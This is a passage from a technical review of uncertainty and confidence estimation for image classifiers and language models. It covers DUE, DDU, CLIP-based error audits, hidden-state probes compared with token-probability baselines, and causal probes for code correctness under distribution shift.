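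In a benchmark on predicting how individuals respond to treatment, DUE also did well at choosing which patients to refer to an expert. Its error was 0.48 after deferring the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty, compared with 0.91 after deferring 10% at random.

DUE's distance guarantee is weak. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit on stretching to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. This allows c to exceed 1, and the lower limit no longer holds when it does. They also acknowledge that reducing the image's resolution breaks the constraint.

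*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU) replaces the Gaussian process with a simpler calculation. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. The density of a feature vector is the sum of these Gaussians, weighted by class frequency. Low density indicates an unfamiliar input. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax output shows whether the input is ambiguous. The table gives the AUROC in percent for detecting unfamiliar images.

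| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 94.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-O, ResNet-50 | 50.7 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-O, VGG-16 | 50.5 | 51.7 | 56.6 |

DDU roughly matched an ensemble on the small images, but on ImageNet-O even its better result was not much better than guessing. The density was almost useless with VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

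DDU's separate treatment of ambiguity helped in choosing which images to label. In a collection with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the softmax classifier never got above about 50%.

### Evidence against distance-preserving training

Spectral normalisation may contribute little when a network already has residual connections. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), adding it to an ordinary ResNet-18 changed the AUROC for house numbers from 94.5% to 94.1%. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) added both spectral normalisation and a residual connection to another network. One ensemble score for house numbers improved from 0.544 to 0.628, and the gain on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 classes was modest.

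A more serious objection is that a method can detect unfamiliar inputs without detecting mistakes. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* tested this on increasingly altered images. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions. The driving scenes require a class for every pixel, and the simulated scenes vary in weather and time of day. SNGP is a related method that applies an approximate Gaussian process to distance-preserving features and derives its uncertainty from the Gaussian process's predictions.

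| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

DDU's density did worse than softmax entropy on all four tests, and worse than guessing on simulated driving. The study reports that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, but on simulated driving the two were practically equal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, which is designed to use softmax entropy alongside the density. It shows that density is a poor replacement for a softmax score, but not whether density helps as an additional input.

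Postels and colleagues warned in 2020 that regularising the features risks overfitting the uncertainty to OOD detection. An uncertainty score should rise when the classifier becomes less accurate, but it can do well on an OOD benchmark by rising on any unfamiliar input. To demonstrate this, they trained classifiers to reconstruct the image from their features as well as predict its class. Giving reconstruction more weight improved OOD detection. It also made the classifiers flag rotated digits and noisy house numbers more readily, although their accuracy on those images barely changed. The OOD results therefore could not show which weight gave the most useful uncertainty.

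Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that constraints meant to prevent collapse can worsen the trade-off between detecting unfamiliar inputs and classifying altered ones correctly. Training the main network and the uncertainty model separately improved the uncertainty estimates, which supports the usual practice of freezing the classifier.

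Pixel distance is a poor measure of what matters in an image. A change in brightness can alter the pixels more than a small tumour does, so preserving distances may keep information about brightness more reliably than information about the tumour. Retraining also requires the original training data and a new round of testing.

### Auditing errors with CLIP

A builder can also use an outside network temporarily to find out what the classifier's errors have in common. *Domino* (2022) groups images by their CLIP-type embeddings, labels and predictions, then looks for text that describes each group. It counts a group as a systematic weakness if the classifier performs worse on that group than on the other images by more than a chosen margin.

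Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried a similar audit on a classifier of 93 dog breeds. CLIP embeddings mostly reflect the main object, so the researchers subtracted each breed's average embedding to bring out the surroundings. They then clustered the images and asked a language model that accepts images to describe each cluster.

The classifier was right on 90% of 887 test images but on only 71% of one cluster, which the language model described as blurry or low-resolution images with cluttered backgrounds. That cluster has 14 images, and the classifier got about four of them wrong. A random group of 14 would have at least four errors about 4% of the time, and there were nine clusters, so the result could be chance. The method also did not assign 53% of the images to any cluster.

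When Alblas and colleagues altered the images, the clusters largely matched the types of alteration. The audit was less useful on military vehicles filmed in Ukraine. Accuracy in one cluster was only 44%, but almost all of its frames came from one low-quality video, and they could have learned that from the file records without CLIP.

A cluster's meaning can also be unclear, as *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out. *GH-ESD* (2025) instead starts from specific hypotheses about what causes the errors and tests them statistically.

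### Blind spots in the second network

CLIP also gives similar embeddings to some images that look very different. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for such pairs by requiring a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a test built from such pairs, covering nine visual patterns that CLIP often misreads, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Fine-tuning improved CLIP's results on this test. The test doesn't measure how common these failures are, because it contains only pairs chosen to be hard for CLIP. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) found that CLIP also does not fully separate real objects from look-alikes such as toys.

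Adding more networks doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested twelve depth-estimation networks on scenes with sheets and posters that can fool them. The spread of the twelve predictions identified failures with an AUROC of only 0.62 for sheets and 0.60 for posters, as one would expect if the networks tend to be fooled together.

A builder can measure this overlap on labelled images. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images and the second network on 150. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 15 images. If both are wrong on 80, the second network is right on only 20 of the classifier's errors. Comparing labels catches those 20, plus any of the 80 on which the networks give different wrong answers. It also raises 70 false alarms, on the images that only the second network gets wrong. The builder should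 repeat the count for the classifier's confident errors, since the confidence model already catches many of the less confident ones.

Networks with the same predictions may have different features. To check, the builder can pair each confident error with a correct prediction that has nearly the same classifier features, and count how many pairs the second network separates. If it separates 150 of 200 pairs, it shares at most a quarter of these blind spots by this measure. Some separated pairs may differ only in something irrelevant, such as the background, so the builder still has to test whether the difference predicts errors.

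To find rarer disagreements, *DiG-IN* (2023) generates images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. Applying this method to an ImageNet classifier and CLIP exposed unexpected failures of CLIP.

### A procedure for finding inherited blind spots

1. Run the classifier and confidence model on new labelled examples from the setting where they will work. Collect the errors that pass the confidence threshold, and have a person check their labels.
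2. Group all the examples, right and wrong, so that each group has an error rate. Start with known details such as the camera, hospital and predicted class, then try CLIP embeddings with the class average subtracted.
3. Measure the error rate of each suspicious group again on fresh examples, because a search through many groups will find some bad ones by chance.
4. Match each confident error in a confirmed group with about ten correct predictions that have the same predicted class and similar confidence.
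5. Train linear and small nonlinear probes to separate the errors from the matched cases. Try the penultimate features first, then earlier layers, then the features of an outside network. Test the probes on examples they did not train on. With 40 errors and 400 correct cases in the test, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so a result below 0.6 is weak evidence.
6. If these probes all fail and there are hundreds of errors, train a copy of the encoder on the images themselves.
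7. Use the earliest success in this sequence to choose the remedy.

| Where the errors first become separable | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate features | The confidence model saw too few such errors | Add examples and keep the same inputs |
| An earlier layer | Later layers discarded the difference | Add that layer as an input |
| An outside network | The classifier did not learn the difference | Add the outside features if the extra computation is affordable |
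| A retrained encoder | The available networks all miss the difference | Use the retrained encoder or a model that reads the raw input |
| Nowhere | The image may not contain the answer, or there are too few errors to tell | Send the whole group to a person, or collect another measurement |

If the group is common, retraining the classifier on more examples from it may be better than any of these additions, because the classifier could stop making the errors. Either way, the final test should use fresh examples and set the old and new confidence models to accept the same share of all predictions. The new inputs are worth keeping if the new model then accepts fewer errors.

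## Language models: what hidden states add to output probabilities

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary from its last hidden state, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities, much as in an image classifier. A confidence model can therefore keep the same design with a few replacements.

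| Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|
| Penultimate features | Hidden states at chosen layers and tokens |
| Class probabilities | Probabilities of the tokens in the answer |
| Predicted class | Generated answer |
| Match between predicted class and label | Grade given to the answer |

MSP has no exact equivalent for language models, because an answer usually has several tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36, their geometric mean is 0.71 and the lowest is 0.5. The product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so the geometric mean is often a fairer score. But all three measure how likely the model was to write those exact words. If the model splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each wording scores low even though the model always gives the same answer.

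### Three levels of access

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, give a further reason to use more than token probabilities. A confidence model can add nothing to a classifier that already outputs the true class probabilities. But a language model mostly learns to predict the next token of a text, not to estimate whether an answer is right. Its hidden states may therefore contain information about correctness that its output probabilities lack, though we can't tell from this argument how much.

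They built three versions of a confidence model. Their "black-box" version has less access than the black-box models for image classifiers.

- The grey-box version reads 20 numbers that summarise the entropy, log-probability and probability of the tokens in the question and the answer, such as the average and the highest value.
- The white-box version adds two hidden states from the middle layer, one at the last token of the question and one at the last token of the answer.
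- The black-box version works from the text alone. A second, open model reads the question and the finished answer, and the confidence model uses that second model's hidden states and token probabilities.

With LLaMA2-7B, the white-box version has 2 × 4,096 + 20 = 8,212 inputs. Liu and colleagues kept the 20 output measures, selected 300 of the hidden-state values most closely related to the label, and fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

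### Which layer, which token and which grade

Liu and colleagues compared the middle layer with the last one, and the last token with an average over all tokens. The results were similar, but the middle layer was usually slightly better, possibly because the last layer specialises in predicting the next token. Adding the question's hidden state to the answer's made little difference.

The choice of token also determines how much of the answer the confidence model has seen. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first tried to predict correctness from the text before the line marked "final answer". An audit then found that 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line. This matters for a system that is supposed to stop bad reasoning early, but not for one that judges finished answers.

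Grading is simple for multiple-choice questions. For free-form answers, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-1 score, which measures how many words it shares with a reference answer, was at least 0.3. This rule can accept wrong answers. For example, "the ninth of May" shares three of its four words with "the seventh of May" and scores 0.75. A confidence model trained on such grades learns to predict grading errors as well as the language model's errors.

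A limit on answer length can also distort the labels. On 600 school mathematics problems, Kirin counted 60.6% of answers as correct when the limit was 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. A probe trained on the 224-token labels would partly learn to predict which answers would be long.

### What the hidden states added in 2024

The table gives the AUROC of Liu and colleagues' three versions for two of their language models. The untrained score is the best of several, such as average entropy, and was chosen after the results were known. TriviaQA tests factual recall, CoQA tests questions about a passage, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

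| Task and model | Best untrained score | Grey-box | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA2-7B | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA3-8B | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| CoQA, LLaMA2-7B | 0.603 | 0.667 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| CoQA, LLaMA3-8B | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.745 |
| MMLU, LLaMA2-7B | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.732 |
| MMLU, LLaMA3-8B | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.766 |
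| Translation, LLaMA2-7B | 0.712 | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.792 |
| Translation, LLaMA3-8B | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.745 | 0.700 |

The white-box version beat the grey-box one in all eight rows and in all four tests with a third model, Gemma-7B. The gains ranged from 0.013 to 0.140, with a median of about 0.03. Liu and colleagues give no intervals, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to produce gains in all 12 tests. This is a more consistent benefit than hidden layers gave image classifiers trained on clean labels.

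The black-box results suggest that hidden states help partly because they encode knowledge of the subject. When Gemma-7B processed LLaMA2-7B's answers, Gemma's hidden states predicted correctness better than LLaMA2's own did on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma encodes better knowledge about these answers. If so, the confidence model was partly checking the answers against knowledge encoded in Gemma, and a builder might do as well by having a stronger model grade them.

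Better ranking did not always come with better probabilities. After recalibration, average entropy had a better Brier score than the white-box version in seven of the nine tests on question answering and translation.

### Code models: a near tie with confidence

Diffusion language models start with a sequence of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could predict which programs written by these models would pass their unit tests. Their probe averages the hidden states of passing programs and of failing programs separately, then scores a new program along the direction from the failing average to the passing average. They compared programs only with others written for the same problem.

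On 95 programs that DiffuCoder-7B wrote for 19 problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.842. The paper's text and table give different AUROCs for token entropy. The text gives 0.838 for token entropy and 0.798 for a measure computed with the answer masked, but the table lists 0.798 for token entropy. The probe's lead over entropy is therefore 0.004 if the text is right and 0.044 if the table is right. The text's figure fits better with the paper's statement that the probe was only slightly ahead of the strongest confidence measure.

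For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 on 448 programs for 56 problems, and the log-probability of the program scored 0.703. Miglani and colleagues conclude that the probes have no consistent advantage. They give no usable intervals because their resampling code merged repeated draws of the same problem. The results therefore do not establish that the two kinds of score are equally good. They also chose each probe's layer by its test results, which favours the probes.

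The probes detected more than programming style. When Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", a DiffuCoder probe separated passing versions from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.67 on 392 programs. But the same signal did not help the model write better code. The model solved 15 of 30 tasks without intervention, 14 with the probe's "passing" direction added to its hidden states, and 5 with the opposite direction added.

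### Physics problems: a gain that might be zero

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, instead studied whether an irrelevant detail changes a model's confidence in the right answer. They wrote families of four physics prompts that differ in one such detail. In one family, which asks for an object's kinetic energy, the floor area of the laboratory varies from 10 to 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly every time, but the probability of its answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the smallest area and the largest. They labelled a family sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5.

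The main comparison used 135 families, 70 of them sensitive. For each family, the prediction came from a model trained on the other 134. A model that combined nine measurements, including entropy and prompt length, had an AUROC of 0.705. Adding hidden states from layer 18 raised it to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.137.

Part of the gain comes from a weak baseline. A classifier fitted to token entropy alone scored 0.727, higher than the combination of nine measurements that included entropy. The 0.772 is only 0.045 above that score. The hidden-state probe alone scored 0.760, which is 0.033 above entropy, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. That interval does not account for the choice of layer 18, which was the best of 28 layers on the same families.

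The probe's advantage looks much larger against a weaker baseline. It beat a classifier that used only the words of the prompt, which scored 0.651, by 0.11. Mishra and colleagues' results therefore support their recommendation to compare probes with fitted uncertainty scores, using the same resampled families for both.

### Noisy questions: information that confidence lacked

The clearest evidence for hidden states comes from questions with typing errors. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, swapped characters in school mathematics problems and gave them to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Accuracy on 400 test problems fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUROC of that confidence fell from 0.666 to 0.575.

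They then fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens. The table gives the regression's AUROC on the noisy test problems.

| Score | Fitted on | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | – | 0.575 | 0.517 to 0.633 |
| Answer's hidden states | 200 noisy problems | 0.665 | – |
| Answer's hidden states | Noisy and clean problems | 0.720 | 0.668 to 0.771 |
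| Question's hidden states, before any answer | Noisy and clean problems | 0.647 | 0.591 to 0.700 |

Training alone does not explain the gain. Yadav and colleagues fitted simpler signals, including entropy, answer length and the lowest token probability, to the same noisy and clean problems, and none reached 0.59. The gain was larger on problems where the swaps left every number unchanged, which suggests that it did not come from altered numbers making the recorded answers wrong. It also appeared with real human misspellings, where AUROC rose from 0.633 to 0.781.

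The result varied with the noise, however. Over four random sets of character swaps, the average gain on the mathematics problems was 0.073 (interval −0.048 to 0.195), and one set produced a loss. On science questions, all four sets produced a gain. The hidden states helped on five of 11 benchmarks and lowered AUROC by 0.070 on one of the other six. For LLaMA-3-8B, which writes from left to right, they raised AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721 on noisy problems but made no clear difference on clean ones.

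Generating extra answers worked better but took more computation. Checking whether one additional answer agreed with the first gave an AUROC of 0.711, and checking ten gave 0.842. Combining the hidden states with one additional answer gave 0.754. With three or more additional answers, agreement alone was better than the combination.

A score for the question alone can improve AUROC in Yadav and colleagues' test, because the test uses one answer per question and so compares answers to different questions. They argue that such a score cannot improve the ranking, because it is almost the same for every possible answer to a question. The hidden states of the question alone raised AUROC by 0.072, about half of the full gain of 0.145, so some of what the probe detected may have been the difficulty of the question.

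### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can have a high AUROC even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard questions and gets 30 right. A probe that detects only question difficulty gives every easy question the same high score and every hard one the same low score.

The 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones form 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 90 × 70 = 6,300 of these, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so the probe orders them correctly. In 3,000 pairs, both questions are easy or both are hard, and the scores tie. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81. If the model answered each question several times, the probe would give all the answers to one question the same score, and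 its AUROC within each question would be 0.5.

Recognising hard questions is still useful if the system answers each question once and can send some to a person. But a signal that takes less computation, such as the length of the question, may work equally well. A probe that recognises only difficulty can't help choose the best of several answers to the same question.

Comparing answers to the same question removes difficulty as a confound. The builder samples several answers to each question, forms pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and counts how often the confidence model scores the right one higher. Miglani and colleagues did this for code, so their probes could not succeed by detecting difficulty alone. A question that the language model always gets wrong supplies no pairs, so builders need to run the ordinary test too.

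### A test before the model commits to an answer

Kirin applied both tests to Ouro-RLTT, a looped language model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. For each question, the model had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the hidden states for the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

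| Baseline | Question set | Baseline AUROC | With hidden states | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | First | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 | 0.129 to 0.365 |
| Token log-probabilities | Second | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 | 0.047 to 0.259 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | Second | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 | −0.006 to 0.109 |

The first test set had 412 answers, 45 of them wrong, and the second had 735, with 59 wrong. The question features include the length of the prompt and the number of reasoning steps that the proof needs. When the baseline included these features, the gain on the second set was about two thirds smaller. Part of the change may be because Kirin also changed how the combined model handled its inputs. The earlier version compressed the hidden states and the simple features together, and the simple features kept almost no weight because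 there were only a handful of them alongside 24,576 hidden-state values.

In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). The baseline with question features did so 52% of the time. Question difficulty therefore cannot explain everything the probe detected.

A simple classifier that used only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs, so the remaining signal was not unique to the hidden states. Timing may explain much of this signal. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others, so it may mainly have detected reasoning that was about to end too soon.

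The within-question result has also not been confirmed elsewhere. The probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics (interval 45% to 61%) and in 57% of 102 pairs on a closely related model (interval 46% to 67%).

### A strong baseline from the text alone

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used far more data. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 each made 144,000 attempts at 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The probe was a small transformer that read hidden states from two layers at each step of the reasoning. The researchers decided in advance that the probe had to beat the best baseline that didn't use hidden states by at least 0.05 in AUROC.

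That baseline used boosted trees with 11 features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both model sizes, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text baseline. This advantage was smaller than the required 0.05.

The probe would have passed for both sizes against a logistic regression on the same 11 features, which scored only 0.755 and 0.738. These results may also underestimate the probe, because for about half of the attempts the stored hidden state for the final step came from an earlier step. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the hidden states contained information that these features lacked.

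To find out which errors the probe missed, Subhnil and colleagues restarted each wrong attempt from several points and sampled new continuations. The table shows the share of wrong attempts to which the probe assigned at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of wrong attempt | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations almost never succeeded, even from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Continuations could succeed until a step partway through | 71% | 81% |
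| Continuations could still succeed at the end | 49% | 47% |

If the probe recognised only difficulty, it should have caught errors of the first type most easily, since those problems were too hard for the model. It missed most of them, so difficulty is not the whole explanation here either. It most often caught the errors that another attempt could most easily have fixed.

The pattern also depended on how they trained the probe. A second probe, trained on the same hidden states to predict the continuations' success rates, reversed the order of the second and third types. The two probes differed in other ways too, so the different training target may not be the only cause.

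### The comparison to run

The builder needs to know whether hidden states improve on the best confidence model that does without them.

1. Collect questions from the intended use and sample at least four answers to each, with enough tokens for the model to finish. Grade the answers and have a person check some of the grades.
2. Divide the data by question, so that all answers to one question are in the same part.
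3. Fit a baseline on the average and lowest token log-probability, the entropy and the length of the answer. Add features of the question that indicate its difficulty, using only what will be available in deployment.
4. Fit a second baseline that also reads the words of the question and the answer. Try boosted trees as well as logistic regression, and keep the stronger baseline.
5. Add the hidden states to that baseline, compressing them separately so that they do not swamp the other inputs. Choose the layer and token on the tuning part.
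6. Measure the gain in AUROC on the test part. Resample whole questions, score both models on each resample, and take the interval of the difference.
7. Repeat the comparison on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question.
8. If the system can afford extra answers, compare both models with the agreement between answers.

The builder should set the smallest worthwhile gain before seeing the test results, as Subhnil and colleagues did, and make sure the test is large enough to detect it. With 135 families, Mishra and colleagues' interval extended about 0.07 on either side of the gain. If the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, narrowing it to 0.03 on either side would take about 700 families.

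If hidden states help the confidence model compare answers to different questions but not answers to the same question, they can still be worth using to decide which questions go to a person. Choosing between answers to one question requires an improvement on answers to the same question. If neither improvement is clear, token probabilities and text features are the better choice, because they are easier to collect and also work with some models whose hidden states are unavailable.

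## Language models: whether the estimator survives a change of task

A company might fit a confidence model on Python programs and later use it on Java, or fit it on trivia questions and use it on medical ones. Most of the gains from hidden states described so far were measured on the kind of question the confidence model was trained on. Much of the gain can disappear when the task changes, and the size of the loss depends partly on what the confidence model has to predict.

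### Two questions about one program

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studied two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. It then read each of its own programs and gave a single-token verdict, Yes or No, on whether the program was correct.

A confidence model can estimate whether the program passes its tests or whether the language model's verdict on it is right. If the language model rejects a faulty program, the verdict is right although the program is wrong. The verdicts were not very reliable, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected) ranging from 57% to 74%.

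If the probabilities are accurate, the chance that a program is correct gives the chance that the verdict on it is right, and vice versa. For example, if a program has a 10% chance of being correct, the verdict "No" has a 90% chance of being right. Ranking programs well is not enough for this conversion. Suppose every program's estimate is 0.3 too high on a new benchmark, which leaves the ranking of programs unchanged. A rejected program with a true chance of 0.1 gets 0.4, so its verdict scores 0.6 instead of 0.9. An accepted program with a true chance of 0.6 gets 0.9, so its verdict scores 0.9 instead of 0.6 and wrongly ranks above the verdict on the rejected program.

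Campos and colleagues tested a change of benchmark and a change of programming language. For the benchmark change, they trained on LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic contest problems, and tested on BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. They also did the reverse. For the language change, they used contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, and kept the training and test problems separate.

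### Finding what controls the verdict

They compared six predictors:

- Confidence is the probability of "Yes" when predicting program correctness, and the probability of the verdict when predicting verdict correctness.
- The probe is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state at the last token of the judging prompt.
- LAT finds the main direction in which correct and faulty programs for the same problem differ. They used it only for program correctness.
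- EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of several programs for one problem spread.
- The value probe and counterfactual simulation use a small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the value probe and counterfactual simulation. Many features in a hidden state accompany right answers in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Huang and colleagues argue that features the language model uses to produce its answer should be more dependable. In one task, the model had to judge whether an item's price lay between two limits. Changing the currency format lowered the AUROC of an ordinary probe from 0.955 to 0.627, but that of counterfactual simulation only from 0.907 to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten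 altered tasks.

For code, Campos and colleagues located the controlling part with a method called distributed alignment search:

1. Take two programs that the language model judged correctly, a base and a source.
2. Run the language model on both and record their hidden states, h_b and h_s, at a chosen layer.
3. Replace part of the base's hidden state with the corresponding part of the source's:

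   h′ = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

4. Continue the base's run from h′ and see which verdict comes out.

The six columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference h_s − h_b that lies along them. For example, if h_b is (2, 5), h_s is (−1, 9) and R has just one column, the first coordinate's direction, then h′ is (−1, 5). Training adjusts R, with the language model frozen, until the base's run produces the source's verdict.

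The value probe is a logistic regression on the six resulting numbers. It scores a verdict by estimating the probability p that the numbers mean "Yes" and taking |p − ½|. A p of 0.95 or 0.05 scores 0.45, and 0.55 scores 0.05. Counterfactual simulation copies the same part of the hidden state into the runs of 16 other programs and measures how consistently those runs then produce the original verdict.

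### What survived in the code study

The table gives the AUROC for verdict correctness, averaged over three divisions of the problems.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | Qwen3-Coder, contests to libraries | Qwen3-Coder, libraries to contests | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
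| Probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe beat confidence by 0.11 in the same language and by 0.09 in a new one. It also beat the better of confidence and the ordinary probe by an average of 0.042 (interval 0.021 to 0.063), even though Campos and colleagues chose the better one separately for each pair of languages. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead of the best alternative in a new language.

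Performance fell further when the benchmark changed. All three trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder did worse than chance on library tasks after training on contest problems. When training was on library tasks and testing on contest problems, the value probe did only slightly better than confidence. For gpt-oss, no predictor scored above 0.61 in either direction.

The value probe's advantage came from the directions it learned, not just from having few inputs. For Qwen3-Coder, the learned directions reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 in a new language, while random sets of six directions reached 0.48 to 0.61. But directions that control the verdict do not always help predict whether it is right. In some gpt-oss layers, swapping them produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet the value probe's AUROC in a new language was 0.52 to 0.58. A builder should therefore choose the layer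 by how well the probe predicts correctness on held-out examples.

After a change of language or benchmark, the correctness of programs was easier to predict than the correctness of verdicts. In a new language, confidence reached 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder, almost the same as before, and the value probe reached 0.810. For gpt-oss, no trained predictor was significantly better than confidence. When moved to a new benchmark, most predictors scored about as well as those trained on it. Programs may be easier because a general rise or fall in the scores doesn't change their ranking but can reverse the order of verdicts.

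Much of this success came from detecting which problems were hard. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read only the problem, before any code existed, had an AUROC of 0.891 in the same language, compared with 0.886 for a probe that read the finished program. When the predictors compared programs for the same problem in a new language, their AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64.

EigenScore needs no labels, but it predicted which contest problems Qwen3-Coder would solve only slightly better than chance. Its AUROC on the language sets was 0.528, compared with 0.774 for confidence. EigenScore measures the spread of hidden states and doesn't check whether the programs give the same outputs, so comparing the outputs directly could still work better.

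### Probes that track belief instead of truth

The value probe measures how firmly the language model holds its verdict, so it gives a high score to a firmly held wrong verdict. A probe trained on right/wrong labels can acquire the same flaw by accident. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested for this by comparing whether an answer was right with whether the model endorsed it when asked.

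Models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones. Suppose a model endorses 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. A probe that detects only endorsement then has an AUROC of 0.85 for correctness, even though it ranks every wrong answer the model endorses above every right answer the model rejects.

Lu tested probes on those two groups. Four language models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics questions and questions about film actors, eight times per question. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, asked the model to judge whether each was correct, and discarded pairs where the model was less than 70% sure of either judgement. The probe's direction was the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Lu measured these states before asking the model to judge its answers.

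Lu then applied the direction from one subject to the other. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that order. A probe that tracked truth would have had an AUROC below 0.5.

This result alone shows that belief outweighed truth in the probe, not that the probe contained no information about truth. Lu therefore estimated a separate direction for each. With μ for the average hidden state of a group, they are

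belief = ½[(μ_right, endorsed − μ_right, rejected) + (μ_wrong, endorsed − μ_wrong, rejected)]

truth = ½[(μ_right, endorsed − μ_wrong, endorsed) + (μ_right, rejected − μ_wrong, rejected)]

On the other subject, the belief direction predicted endorsement with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93, while the truth direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The difference remained after Lu adjusted for the probability and length of the answers. This may be because belief comes in degrees. If a model is 99% sure of its endorsed right answers and 80% sure of its endorsed wrong ones, the supposed truth direction still partly measures strength of belief.

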